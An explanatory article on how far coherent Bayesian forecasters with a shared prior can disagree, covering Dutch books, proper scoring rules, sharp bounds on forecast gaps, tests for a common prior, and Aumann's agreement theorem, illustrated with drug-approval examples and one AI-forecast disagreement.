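# Disagreement among coherent probabilistic forecasters and the limits of opinion pooling

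## What do coherence and pooling mean?

A probabilistic forecast assigns an event a probability between 0% and 100%. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 90% chance that regulators will approve a drug next year, and Tom thinks there is a 10% chance. Must one of them have reasoned badly? And what should a third person believe if they know only these two numbers? Statisticians, economists and philosophers study the first question as coherence and the second as opinion pooling.

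Forecasts about artificial intelligence include real examples of such pairs. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. They discussed the chance that AI systems will set off a runaway improvement of AI software within about three years. Erdil put it at 10–20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%, and both estimates are consistent with the rules of probability.

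### Degrees of belief, and how evidence moves them

In this literature, a probability is a degree of belief, measured by a betting price. When Ruth says 90%, she considers 90 cents the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if the drug is approved, and she is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price. Odds express the same belief as a ratio, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. Ruth's 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and Tom's 10% is odds of 1 to 9.

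The conditional probability of an event A given evidence G, written P(A given G), is the probability of A assuming that G holds. It equals P(A and G) divided by P(G), which is the share of cases where G holds in which A holds too. Bayes' rule says that the odds on A after learning G equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times more likely G is if A is true than if A is false.

Suppose Ruth and Tom both start at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, because half of all comparable drugs win approval. Ruth then reads a favourable summary of the clinical trial. Of the drugs that win approval, 90% have a favourable summary, compared with 10% of those that fail. A favourable summary is therefore nine times as likely for a drug that will win approval, so Ruth's odds rise to 9 to 1. Tom has not seen the summary, but he has read an inspector's report on the factory, which is just as reliable a guide. The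 report is bad, so his odds fall to 1 to 9.

So the answer to the first question is no. Ruth and Tom shared a prior, the probability distribution that both would hold before receiving any private information. The difference between 90% and 10% comes entirely from their private information, which is what each knew and the other did not.

### Coherence for one forecaster

The minimum requirement for a forecaster is to be *individually coherent*, which means that her probabilities obey the probability axioms: no probability is below 0, a certainty gets 1, and the probability that one or the other of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who used the word "coherent" in this sense in 1937, tied the axioms to betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of an agent who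 believes a statement to degree 51% and its denial to degree 51%. She will pay 51 cents for a $1 ticket on each, or $1.02 in all. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she loses two cents whether or not the statement is true.

As in the example, whenever someone's betting prices break the axioms, some set of bets at those prices (a "Dutch book") guarantees them a loss. Conversely, a theorem from 1955 shows that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The argument also applies to changes of belief. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, describes an agent who sells a bet for 50 cents and later buys it back for 60; with a small side bet added, the agent loses two cents whatever happens. Philosophers use cases like this to defend updating by conditional probability, which is what Bayes' rule does.

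The sure loss looks more like a symptom of something wrong with the incoherent agent's prices than like the harm itself. The agent doesn't have to bet, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a bookmaker who took the other side of the same bets would give the agent a sure gain.

A second argument uses the Brier score instead of a bookmaker. The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and the scores for several events are added together. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) compares two forecasts for a pair of events, one of which cannot happen without the other. For example, the events could be a drug's approval by June and its approval by December. One forecast gives 60% to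 June and 90% to December. The other gives 95% to June and 55% to December, which breaks the axioms because a drug approved by June is also approved by December. The table shows the scores of both forecasts and of a third that gives 75% to each date.

| What happens | 60% June, 90% December | 95% June, 55% December | 75% for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by June | 0.17 | 0.205 | 0.125 |
| Approval after June, by December | 0.37 | 1.105 | 0.625 |
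| No approval by December | 1.17 | 1.205 | 1.125 |

The incoherent forecast does worse than either of the others on every line. Each forecast can be drawn as a point, with June on one axis and December on the other. The three possible outcomes are then the corners (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the coherent forecasts fill the triangle between them. The Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for the actual outcome. The incoherent forecast, (0.95, 0.55), lies outside the triangle. The nearest point in the triangle, (0.75, 0.75), is closer to all three corners, so it scores better whatever happens.

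Predd and colleagues proved that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better whatever happens, and that no forecast does so against a coherent one. Their proof covers every continuous "proper" scoring rule, meaning one under which a forecaster expects the best score only if she reports what she believes. Someone who believes 60% expects a Brier penalty of 0.24 if she says 60% and 0.2425 if she says 65%. Under absolute error, which is not proper, the same exaggeration would lower her expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47. According to *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014), de Finetti proved that anyone who wants to pass both the betting test and the Brier test must give the same forecasts for both.

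People do fail these tests, and *Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* includes experts among them. But the tests only constrain each person's own forecasts across related events. Ruth must give 10% to the drug's not winning approval, and her probability of approval by June can't exceed her probability of approval by December, but neither rule connects her forecasts to Tom's. If the drug wins approval, she scores 0.01 and he scores 0.81; if it doesn't, the scores are reversed, so neither forecast scores better in both cases. Even forecasts of 0% and 100% would pass. Individual coherence therefore sets no limit on the gap, the absolute difference between two people's probabilities for the same event.

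### Coherence for a group

Limiting the gap between forecasts requires an assumption that links the forecasters. *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions* (Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, 1995) defines an expert as someone who knows more than the decision maker consulting them, but who would agree with the decision maker if both had the same information. Everyone's stated probabilities must then be consistent with one overall distribution that they all shared at the start.

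Two forecasts X and Y of an event A are *jointly coherent* if they could have arisen as X = P(A given G) and Y = P(A given H), where G and H are the two forecasters' bodies of information and P is the same probability distribution in both formulas. Economists call such forecasts "feasible", which *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (2023) explains as being compatible with Bayesian updating under a common prior.

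Joint coherence is a property of the whole pattern of possible forecasts, and one pair is seldom enough to determine whether it holds. Suppose that 100 of 200 drugs like the one above win approval, and that once a drug's fate is known, its trial summary gives no further information about its factory inspection. The forecasts then form a jointly coherent pattern: Ruth and Tom both say 90% for 82 of the drugs, both say 10% for another 82, and for the remaining 36, one says 90% and the other 10%.

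If Tom instead says 10% exactly when Ruth says 90%, and 90% exactly when she says 10%, then the drugs to which Ruth gives 90% are the same drugs to which Tom gives 10%. Under a shared prior, one set of drugs cannot have two different chances of approval. This problem does not depend on the size of the gap. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) rules out, for the same reason, a pair in which one forecaster says 1/5 exactly when the other says 2/5. *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions* (Burdzy and Pitman, 2019) shows that if one forecast always equals 1 minus the other, the two are jointly coherent only when both are always 50%.

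De Finetti's betting argument has a counterpart for groups. Arieli and colleagues proved that forecasts are jointly coherent if and only if no dealer can expect a profit from trades in which each forecaster expects to lose nothing. The dealer's trades with each forecaster may depend only on that forecaster's own number. If the trades with Tom also depended on Ruth's number, an offer would give Tom new information, and 10 cents might no longer be his fair price. So the dealer has to buy a ticket from anyone who says 10% and sell one to anyone who says 90%, on all 200 drugs. When Tom says 10% and Ruth says 90%, the dealer buys from him for 10 cents, sells to her for 90, and keeps 80 cents whatever the regulators decide. The 36 splits bring in $28.80. When both forecasters say 90%, the dealer sells two tickets per drug, 81 of the 82 drugs win approval, and the payouts exceed the takings by $14.40.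 The dealer loses another $14.40 on the drugs to which both give 10%, and so breaks even overall. In the mirrored pattern, where Ruth and Tom split every time, the same dealer would make 80 cents on every drug.

Roger Cooke, who worked with expert probabilities every day, wrote in a comment printed with the 1995 paper that he could not recall a real situation in which a shared prior was plausible. Simon French, another commentator, preferred to treat experts' statements as data for the decision maker's own model, without addressing their inner beliefs. Dawid and colleagues accepted that the assumption could be too strong in general, but argued that it would be rash to rely on the opinion of someone whose view of the world conflicts with one's own, and that discussion beforehand might bring the priors together.

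Cooke's complaint seems right about most expert panels. It also shows that a group can be jointly incoherent without anyone having made an error of reasoning. Suppose that Ruth had started at 90% and Tom at 10%, and that neither ever learned anything. Each would be individually coherent, but the pair would be jointly incoherent. Reading "incoherent" in a paper on groups as a charge of irrationality therefore confuses two definitions, and Burdzy and Pitman warn that the term has several other meanings elsewhere.

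| | Individually coherent | Jointly coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | One forecaster's probabilities | Several forecasters' probabilities for an event |
| Requires | The probability axioms | One shared prior, updated on different information |
| Example of failure | 51% for a statement and 51% for its denial | Tom says 10% exactly when Ruth says 90% |
| Limit on the gap | None | Large gaps can occur only so often |

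### Calibration, and what a pool is for

A forecaster can be coherent in either sense and still be wrong. For example, someone who forecasts a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every morning in the desert is individually coherent, but she is not calibrated, because it rarely rains there. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the events to which she gives probability x, a fraction x happen.

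Two calibrated forecasters can give different probabilities for the same event. Dawid and colleagues give the case of an insurance broker who must judge whether Mr Smith, a 42-year-old travelling salesman, will have a motor accident next year. The broker's tables show a rate of 11% for 42-year-olds and 18% for travelling salesmen. Both figures are correct for their groups, and they are jointly coherent because they come from one population. But neither is the rate for 42-year-old travelling salesmen, which the tables are too coarse to show.

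A forecaster can also be calibrated without being informative. One who said 50% for each of the 200 drugs would be perfectly calibrated, since half of them win approval, and would have a Brier score of 0.25 per drug. Ruth is also calibrated, but her average score is 0.09 because her private information lets her move away from 50% and be right nine times in ten when she does. Forecasting studies rely on the Brier score because it rewards both calibration and informativeness.

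An opinion pool is a rule that combines several probabilities for an event into one, for a decision maker who has the forecasts but not the evidence behind them. Sharing the evidence would be better, but there may be too much of it, it may be confidential, or the experts may be unable to say what their judgments are based on.

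## How far apart can forecasters with a shared prior be?

On 36 of their 200 drugs (18%), one of Ruth and Tom forecasts 90% and the other 10%, yet their forecasts are jointly coherent. A shared prior therefore allows very large gaps but limits how often they can occur. In *Contradictory Predictions*, Burdzy and Pal (2019) calculated the exact limit for every gap above 50 percentage points. When mathematicians who study this problem write just "coherent", as they usually do, they always mean jointly coherent.

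### The limit for two forecasters

Write d for the size of the gap, so that d = 0.9 stands for 90 points. Burdzy and Pal proved that if two forecasters are jointly coherent and d is greater than 1/2, the probability that they differ by at least d is at most

2(1 − d) / (2 − d).

The probability here is under the shared prior. The limit is sharp, meaning that for each d some jointly coherent pair reaches it.

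The limit can be lower if we know more about the forecasters' private information. Suppose Tom reads only the inspector's report, while Ruth reads both the report and the trial summary, so she knows everything he knows. Burdzy and Pitman showed that the limit is then 1 − d. They also conjectured a limit of 2d(1 − d) for forecasts that are statistically independent, meaning that hearing one gives no information about the other. Cichomski and Petrov proved this in *A combinatorial proof of the Burdzy-Pitman conjecture* (2022).

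| Gap of at least | Any private information | Independent forecasts | One forecaster knows all that the other knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 points | 57.1% | 48.0% | 40% |
| 70 points | 46.2% | 42.0% | 30% |
| 80 points | 33.3% | 32.0% | 20% |
| 90 points | 18.2% | 18.0% | 10% |
| 95 points | 9.5% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 99 points | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1% |

So with different private information, two people like Ruth and Tom could be 80 points apart on a third of all drugs, nearly twice as often as in the original example. They could be 99 points apart in at most one case in fifty.

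A small example reaches the limit for d = 0.9. Eleven drugs are up for approval, and everyone knows that exactly two will win. Ruth has a source who tells her the name of one winner. Tom has a source who tells him the name of the other. Ruth gives her winner 100%. One of the ten remaining drugs will also win, and she can't tell which, so she gives each of them 10%. Tom does the same with his winner. Now pick one of the eleven drugs at random. There are three possibilities, or "cells":

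| The drug is | Probability | Ruth | Tom | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winner Ruth knows | 1/11 | 100% | 10% | Yes |
| The winner Tom knows | 1/11 | 10% | 100% | Yes |
| Any other drug | 9/11 | 10% | 10% | No |

Both forecasters are calibrated, since the drugs each is sure of always win and one in ten of the others wins. They are 90 points apart with probability 2/11, or 18.2%, which is the most the formula allows. For other values of d, the first two cells each have probability (1 − d)/(2 − d), the third has probability d/(2 − d), and the 10% becomes 1 − d.

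In this example the prior probability of approval is 2/11. If nine drugs are approved and two fail, and the sources identify the failures, the same gaps appear with a prior of 9/11. Burdzy and Pitman note that mixtures of the two versions cover every prior in between, so at d = 0.9 any prior from 18% to 82% allows the full 18.2%. They left open the exact limit for priors outside that range.

### Why the limit holds

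Jim Pitman found a short proof of a slightly weaker limit, 2(1 − d), which is 20% when d = 0.9. It uses only the fact that each forecaster expects to be calibrated under the shared prior. The proof for d = 0.9 is as follows.

1. Probabilities lie between 0% and 100%, so if two of them are 90 points apart, one is at most 10% ("low") and the other is at least 90% ("high").
2. Take the cases in which Ruth is low and Tom is high, and divide them according to whether the drug wins approval.
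3. If the drug wins, Ruth was low on a winner. Because she is calibrated, this happens in at most a tenth of the cases in which she is low.
4. If the drug fails, Tom was high on a loser. This happens in at most a tenth of the cases in which he is high.
5. Hence the probability that Ruth is low and Tom is high is at most 0.1 × (probability that Ruth is low + probability that Tom is high). Swapping the names gives the matching inequality for the cases in which Tom is low and Ruth is high.
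6. Add the two inequalities. Ruth is never low and high at once, so her two probabilities add up to at most 1, and so do Tom's. The total is at most 0.1 × 2, or 20%.

When two forecasts differ by at least 90 percentage points, one of the forecasters gave a probability of 10% or less to what actually happened. A calibrated forecaster does that at most a tenth of the time, so two calibrated forecasters can differ this much at most a fifth of the time. The argument fails when the gap d is 1/2 or less, because a forecast of 50% then counts as both low and high.

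The proof allows for slightly more error than is possible. It assumes that Ruth can be wrong 10% of the time when her forecast is low and that Tom can be wrong 10% of the time when his is high. But if Ruth says exactly 10%, Tom has to say 100% to be 90 points away from her, and a calibrated forecaster who says 100% is never wrong.

To get from 20% to the exact figure, Burdzy and Pal compare the groups of cases that each forecaster considers possible. Suppose Ruth's information narrows the drug down to a group G, and Tom's narrows it down to a group H. The approval rates in the two groups cannot differ by more than the share of their combined members that belong to only one group. In the example with eleven drugs, Ruth's group might be the ten drugs she is unsure about, and Tom's might be the one winner he knows, which is among those ten. Nine of the ten drugs are then in Ruth's group only,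 and the gap is 90 points.

A gap of at least 90 points therefore requires an overlap of at most a tenth of the combined membership. The combined membership is G plus H minus the overlap, so the overlap is at most (G + H)/11. If each of Ruth's possible forecasts clashes with at most one of Tom's, and vice versa, we can add up this bound over all the clashing pairs without counting any group twice. Ruth's groups have a total probability of at most 1, and so do Tom's, so the probability that their forecasts clash is at most 2/11.

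The problem is harder when a single forecast clashes with several others, as when Ruth says 3% and Tom might say 94% or 97%. Burdzy and Pal change the example in many steps, reducing the number of different forecasts without making large gaps any rarer, until only the simple case is left. Reaching this result took a decade. The first limit on the chance of a 90-point gap, which Burdzy published in 2009, was 50%.

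### The jump at 50 points, and the average gap

The formula rises to two thirds as d falls towards 1/2, but the true limit at d = 1/2 is 100%. For example, suppose that half of all drugs win approval, that Ruth knows only this, and that Tom knows the regulators' decision in advance. Ruth always says 50% and Tom always says 0% or 100%, so they are always exactly 50 points apart.

Tom's and Ruth's forecasts couldn't differ by 51 points or more every time. If Tom still knows the answer, Ruth would have to say 49% or less for every drug that succeeds and 51% or more for every drug that fails. She would then be giving higher probabilities to the failures than to the successes, which a calibrated forecaster cannot do.

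More generally, no jointly coherent pair can be more than 50 points apart on average. Arieli and colleagues proved a closely related result about the squared gap, whose average can be at most p(1 − p), where p is the prior. This is also the expected Brier score of someone who always forecasts p. Their argument is geometric, but a few lines of algebra do the same job. Let a be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Subtract p from a and from each of the two forecasts, and call the results a′, x and y. Because both forecasters are calibrated, the average of a′x equals the average of x², and the average of a′y equals the average of y². Now multiply out (a′ − x − y)² and take the average. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

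average of (a′ − x − y)² = p(1 − p) − average of (x − y)².

The left-hand side is an average of squares, so it can't be negative, and the average squared gap therefore can't exceed p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. The average gap is at most the square root of the average squared gap, so it can't exceed 1/2, or 50 points. Ruth and Tom are 80 points apart in 18% of cases and agree in the rest, so their average gap is 14.4 points.

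Burdzy and Pitman give a tighter limit for the average gap, 2p(1 − p), which is small for rare events. If the prior is 10%, the average gap is at most 18 points. If it is 1%, the average gap is at most about 2 points. Two people who share a 1% prior can still end up at 5% and 95%, but gaps that large can occur no more than 2.2% of the time.

The arrangement that pushes forecasters furthest apart depends on how heavily one counts large gaps. With a prior of 50%, telling one forecaster everything and the other nothing gives the largest average gap and the largest average squared gap. The average cubed gap under this arrangement is 0.125, but Arieli and colleagues reach 0.148 with a three-cell arrangement in which both forecasters say 67% half of the time, and one says 67% and the other 0% the rest of the time. *Coherent distributions* (Kravchenko, 2024) reports that telling one forecaster everything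 and the other nothing stops being the best arrangement when the gap is raised to a power above about 2.26.

### More than two forecasters

A panel has more chances to disagree than a pair. Cichomski and Osękowski (2024), in *Contradictory predictions with multiple agents*, extended the limit to n jointly coherent forecasters. For d above 1/2, the probability that the highest and lowest forecasts are at least d apart is at most

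n(1 − d) / (2 − d),

or 100% if that is smaller. This limit is sharp too.

The limit grows in proportion to the number of forecasters, which they had not expected. It might have grown with the number of pairs, of which eleven people form 55. Pitman's reasoning helps to explain why it doesn't. If the highest and lowest forecasts are 90 points apart, at least one person on the panel gave 10% or less to what happened. Each person does that at most a tenth of the time, so a panel of n people can have such a gap at most n tenths of the time. The exact limit is slightly lower, at n elevenths.

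With eleven forecasters, then, the limit at d = 0.9 reaches 100%, and some panels are 90 points apart on every question. In one such panel, a fair coin decides whether an event A happens. If A happens, randomly assigned information leads one forecaster to say 10%, another to say 100%, and the other nine to say 90%. If A does not happen, it leads one to say 90%, another to say 0%, and the other nine to say 10%. The highest and lowest forecasts are 90 points apart in both cases.

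It may look as if somebody on this panel must be bad at forecasting. To check, follow one member through 22 typical rounds, in which A happens 11 times:

| The member says | A happens | A doesn't happen | Share in which A happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 90% | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Every forecast is calibrated, and the same table holds for all eleven members because their roles are redrawn at random each round. In Cichomski and Osękowski's version, the forecasters sit in a circle and the misled one is always next to the one who knows the answer, but choosing the two at random works just as well.

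In an earlier paper, *The maximal difference among expert's opinions*, Cichomski and Osękowski (2021) found the largest possible average distance between the highest and lowest forecasts. It is 1/2 for two forecasters, 2 − √2 for three, 7/2 − 2√2 for four, and (n − 2)/(n − 1) for n ≥ 5.

| Forecasters | Greatest probability of a 90-point gap | Greatest average widest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2% | 50.0 points |
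| 3 | 27.3% | 58.6 points |
| 4 | 36.4% | 67.2 points |
| 5 | 45.5% | 75.0 points |
| 6 | 54.5% | 80.0 points |
| 11 | 100% | 90.0 points |
| 101 | 100% | 99.0 points |

The panel of eleven reaches both limits at once, since its lowest and highest forecasts are 90 points apart in every round, even though nine members always agree with each other. These are worst cases, and most panels will be much closer together. But the range from the lowest to the highest forecast is a poor guide to whether a large panel shares a prior.

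### Single cases and chosen cases

These results all limit how often large gaps occur. The only gap they rule out entirely is d = 1, where the formula gives zero, so two jointly coherent forecasters will never say 0% and 100% about the same event. Any smaller gap can happen, so a single pair of forecasts like 1% and 99% doesn't rule out a shared prior.

For gaps of 50 points or less, there is no general limit on frequency at all. The forecasts of Erdil and Kokotajlo about a runaway improvement of AI software, for example, are at least 30 points apart. Unless Kokotajlo's figure is well above 60%, the Burdzy–Pal limit has nothing to exclude here, even if the two were to disagree in the same way on a thousand similar questions. (Other patterns in those thousand answers might still rule out a shared prior. If one person were always the higher of the two, for example, that would be enough.)

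The limits also apply only to probabilities calculated from the shared prior. In the example with eleven drugs, the chance of a 90-point gap is 18% before the sources talk. Once Ruth hears the name of her winner, she is certain that Tom gives that drug 10%. So a forecaster with good private information may have good reason to expect others to disagree with her, and she need not conclude that they reason badly or started from a different prior.

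In practice, people rarely choose questions at random. A journalist who writes only about drugs on which Ruth and Tom disagree would cover the 36 splits and leave out the other 164 drugs. The two forecasters would be 80 points apart on every drug in the articles, even though the limit for a gap that large is 33%. The limit still holds because it applies to all 200 drugs. Conference organisers and survey designers who look for controversial questions select in the same way.

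Choosing the forecasters has a similar effect. An organiser who wants a lively debate and can pick any two members of the panel of eleven will always find a pair 90 points apart. The limit for two forecasters doesn't apply to this pair, because the organiser chose them after seeing all eleven forecasts. The formula should use the size of the pool, which may be much larger than the number of people on the stage.

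For rare events, the selection can be even more misleading. Burdzy and Pitman describe a 1980 construction by Lester Dubins and Pitman, which we can illustrate with alarms. A disaster has a prior probability of 1%, and 99 forecasters each watch one alarm. If the disaster is coming, all 99 alarms ring. If it isn't, exactly one alarm rings, at random. A forecaster whose alarm is silent says 0%. Each alarm has a 1% chance of ringing because of a disaster and a 1% chance (99% × 1/99) of being the single false alarm, so a forecaster who hears a ring correctly says 50%.

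On an ordinary day, 98 forecasters say 0% and one says 50%. The average of the 99 forecasts is about half a percent, but a newspaper that always quotes the highest forecast will print 50% every day for an event with a prior of 1%, even though all the forecasters are calibrated and share that prior.

### Testing for a shared prior

An analyst with enough forecasts can test whether a shared prior could have produced them, without seeing any of the private information. The test requires the joint distribution of the forecasts, which for Ruth and Tom is how often each pair of forecasts occurs.

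The easiest check for a shared prior is to compare the forecasters' averages. Under a shared prior, each forecaster's average forecast equals the prior probability, because expected upward and downward revisions cancel out, so the averages must be equal. Ruth and Tom both average 50%. If Ruth averaged 60% over a long run of questions and Tom averaged 40%, they would fail the check, however small the gap on each question.

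Two forecasters can have equal averages and still be jointly incoherent. In the mirrored pattern, where Tom always says the opposite of Ruth, both average 50%. Dawid and colleagues found a complete test for two forecasters in 1995, and Arieli and colleagues later connected it with the economics of trade and agreement. Applying the test to Ruth and Tom only requires counting. Ruth says 90% about 100 drugs, so 90 of those should win. Tom says 10% about 100 drugs, so only 10 of those should win. At least 80 of Ruth's 90 winners must therefore be drugs to which Tom gives 90%, the only other forecast he makes. By the same reasoning, there must be at least 80 drugs to which both give 10%. That leaves at most 40 of the 200 drugs on which they can split. They split on 36, so they pass.

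The full test repeats this count for every possible set of Ruth's forecasts and every possible set of Tom's. Some shared prior and private information could have produced the forecasts if and only if they pass every time. Checking only simple ranges, such as all forecasts above 70%, is not enough, because Arieli and colleagues constructed a pattern that passes for every such range but is still jointly incoherent.

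They also worked out how often two forecasters can disagree, depending on the size of the gap, when both have a prior of 50% and always say either r or 1 − r. The two must agree in at least a share 2r − 1 of cases. That is 80% of cases when r = 90%, but only a third when r = 67%. Two people who share a prior can therefore contradict each other on two questions out of three, provided their forecasts are never more than 33 points apart.

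Cichomski and Osękowski (2023), in *Coherent Distributions on the Square*, give another version of the test that may be easier to picture. A pattern of forecasts is jointly coherent exactly when it can be divided into two parts, one for events that happen and one for events that don't, so that both forecasters are calibrated. The test is whether any set of outcomes, not necessarily the true one, would make both forecasters calibrated. For the mirrored pattern, none would. When the forecasts take only a few different values, finding such a division is a linear programming problem that standard software can solve for any number of forecasters.

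With three or more forecasters, testing them two at a time is not enough. Suppose first that Ruth's and Tom's forecasts are independent random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. Two people who both know something about the same event can give independent forecasts if the event happens exactly when their forecasts add up to more than 100%. When Ruth says 70%, the event happens if Tom says more than 30%, which has a 70% chance.

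Suppose a third forecaster, Uma, joins them, with forecasts that are random in the same way and unrelated to theirs. Each pair is jointly coherent, but Arieli and colleagues show that the three together are not. Their proof uses a dealer like the one who traded with Ruth and Tom. For each event, the dealer sells a $1 ticket to everyone whose forecast is above two thirds and buys one from everyone whose forecast is below one third, always at the forecaster's own price. On average, she takes in 67 cents more per event from selling tickets than she spends buying them. In the worst case, she pays out an average of 56 cents more per event on the tickets she sold than she collects on those she bought. Her average profit is therefore at least 11 cents per event however the events turn out, which is impossible under a shared prior.

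Arieli and colleagues prove that any spread of forecasts, however narrow, becomes jointly incoherent if enough people draw their forecasts from it independently. In a large crowd with a shared prior, the forecasts must be related to each other, because everyone is tracking the same event.

### Why the test needs many questions

A single question gives only one combination of forecasts. Dawid and colleagues show how to build the joint distribution from a long sequence of events, such as rain on successive days. They record all the forecasts for each event and take the long-run frequencies.

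The prior can differ from question to question. Burdzy and Pitman note that any mixture of jointly coherent patterns is jointly coherent. If Ruth and Tom share a prior about drugs and also share one about elections, their combined record should pass the test as well. But two sets of forecasts that fail separately may pass when combined. For example, Ruth could be 20 points above Tom on every drug and 20 points below him on every election, and the differences would cancel out in the combined average.

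A short record can also exceed the limit by chance. Suppose two forecasters with a shared prior differ by 90 points as often as the limit allows, 18% of the time, on unrelated questions. Over 20 questions, they still have a 29% chance of being that far apart on five or more, which is a quarter of the questions. Over 200 questions, the chance of reaching a quarter falls to about 1%. An analyst with 20 questions could hardly tell this pair from one with different priors.

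The problem is worse when the questions are related. Suppose a hundred questions all depend on whether one new technology works, and Ruth has inside knowledge about it that Tom lacks. The two may then be far apart on all hundred, but this tells the analyst about as much as one large gap would. How much the analyst learns depends on the number of independent questions, and a long questionnaire about a single subject may contain very few.

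It is simpler to check whether forecasts could come from a shared prior once the outcomes are known. The analyst can sort the forecasts by whether the event happened, and *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* shows which pairs of forecast distributions, one for each outcome, Bayesian updating from a shared prior can produce. For a yes-or-no event, it is enough to check each forecaster separately. As Dawid and colleagues observed, if every forecaster is calibrated on the same series of events, the frequencies in that series have the form of a shared prior updated on different information, whatever the forecasters believed at the start.

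The limits on the gap therefore apply to any two people who are calibrated on the same questions, even if they would deny sharing a prior. If they are 90 points apart on more than 2/11 of those questions, at least one of them will turn out to be miscalibrated on the full set. We can know this before seeing the outcomes, but we need the outcomes to find out who is miscalibrated. If the questions were picked because the two disagree, the miscalibration may come entirely from the picking. Ruth is perfectly calibrated across all eleven drugs, but of the two drugs on which she and Tom disagree, the one she gives 10% always wins.

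## Can disagreement last once evidence is shared?

The limits on the gap apply to forecasters who don't share their private information. Suppose that Ruth and Tom, who have the same prior, meet to discuss one of the 36 drugs on which they disagree. Ruth shows Tom the favourable trial summary, and Tom shows Ruth the bad factory report. They now have the same evidence as well as the same prior, so they must assign the same probability. The summary multiplies the odds by nine and the report divides them by nine, which leaves both forecasters at 50%.

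Ruth and Tom could reach agreement without showing each other any documents. Ruth says 90% only after reading a favourable summary, so Tom can infer all he needs to know about the summary from her forecast, and Ruth can likewise infer what Tom read from his 10%. When people share a prior, learning that someone disagrees with them gives them evidence.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people share a prior, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Their probabilities become common knowledge when they tell each other the numbers and trust each other.

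To prove this, suppose it were common knowledge that Ruth says 90% and Tom says 10%. Start with the cases that Ruth can't rule out. Add every case that Tom couldn't rule out in any of those, then every case that Ruth couldn't rule out in any of the new ones, and continue until there is nothing to add. The resulting collection splits exactly into groups of cases that Ruth can't tell apart, and also into groups that Tom can't tell apart. Because the forecasts are common knowledge, Ruth says 90% everywhere in the collection. The event therefore has a 90% chance in each of her groups, and so 90% in the whole collection. By the same argument with Tom's groups, it has a 10% chance in the whole collection, which is a contradiction because Ruth and Tom share one prior.

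Two people's knowing each other's forecasts isn't enough to make them agree, as an example adapted from Aumann shows. An envelope contains the name of one of four drugs, each equally likely. Everyone knows that drugs 1 and 4 will win approval and that drugs 2 and 3 will fail. Ruth learns only whether the name is one of the first two or one of the last two. Tom learns only whether it is drug 4. Each then forecasts whether the drug in the envelope will win approval.

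| Drug in the envelope | Approved? | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | No | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | No | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | Yes | 50% | 100% |

Suppose the envelope contains drug 1. Ruth knows it is drug 1 or 2, so she can work out that Tom says 33%. Tom knows that Ruth says 50%, because she says that whichever drug it is. But Tom doesn't know that Ruth knows his number. As far as he can tell, the envelope might contain drug 3, and then Ruth would think it could be drug 4, in which case he would say 100%. Because the forecasts aren't common knowledge, Ruth can stay at 50% and Tom at 33%.

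Aumann's proof also relies on four further assumptions that the short statement of the theorem leaves out, which Lederman identifies in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*. It must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both update by conditional probability, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that they update only on truths. If any one of these is weakened, people with a shared prior can have different forecasts that are common knowledge. The first seems the most likely to fail in practice. If Ruth and Tom share a prior but aren't sure that they do, each may attribute the other's forecast to a strange prior and keep their own.

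### Agreement by announcement

Aumann's theorem shows that two people must end up agreeing, but it doesn't describe how they reach agreement. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) supplies a process in which two people with a shared prior take turns announcing their current probabilities, and each revises after hearing the other. If each could have learned only finitely many things, they reach the same probability after finitely many announcements.

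With drug 1 in the envelope, the conversation goes as follows.

1. Ruth says 50%. She would say that in any case, so Tom learns nothing.
2. Tom says 33%. He would have said 100% for drug 4, so both now know that it isn't drug 4.
3. Ruth says 50% again. If the envelope contained drug 3, she would now be sure of it and would say 0%. So it isn't drug 3.
4. Tom, left with drugs 1 and 2, says 50%.

Tom changed his mind because Ruth repeated the same number. Each announcement rules out the cases in which the speaker would have said something else. Because there are finitely many cases, the announcements eventually stop ruling any out. The forecasts are then common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

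Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two people with a shared prior who update correctly can repeat the same conflicting forecasts for any number of rounds before one suddenly comes to agree with the other. Four decades later, their *Rational Dialogues* (2023) gave an example in which the two speakers say 25% four times in all and then both switch to 75%. It also proved that two such people could produce any finite sequence of announcements, provided that whenever one says 0% or 100%, the other agrees at once. A transcript that meets this condition therefore can't prove that the speakers lack a shared prior. But the proof works backwards from the transcript and adds whatever cases are needed to produce the numbers, so it doesn't make it likely that a real stalemate arose in this way.

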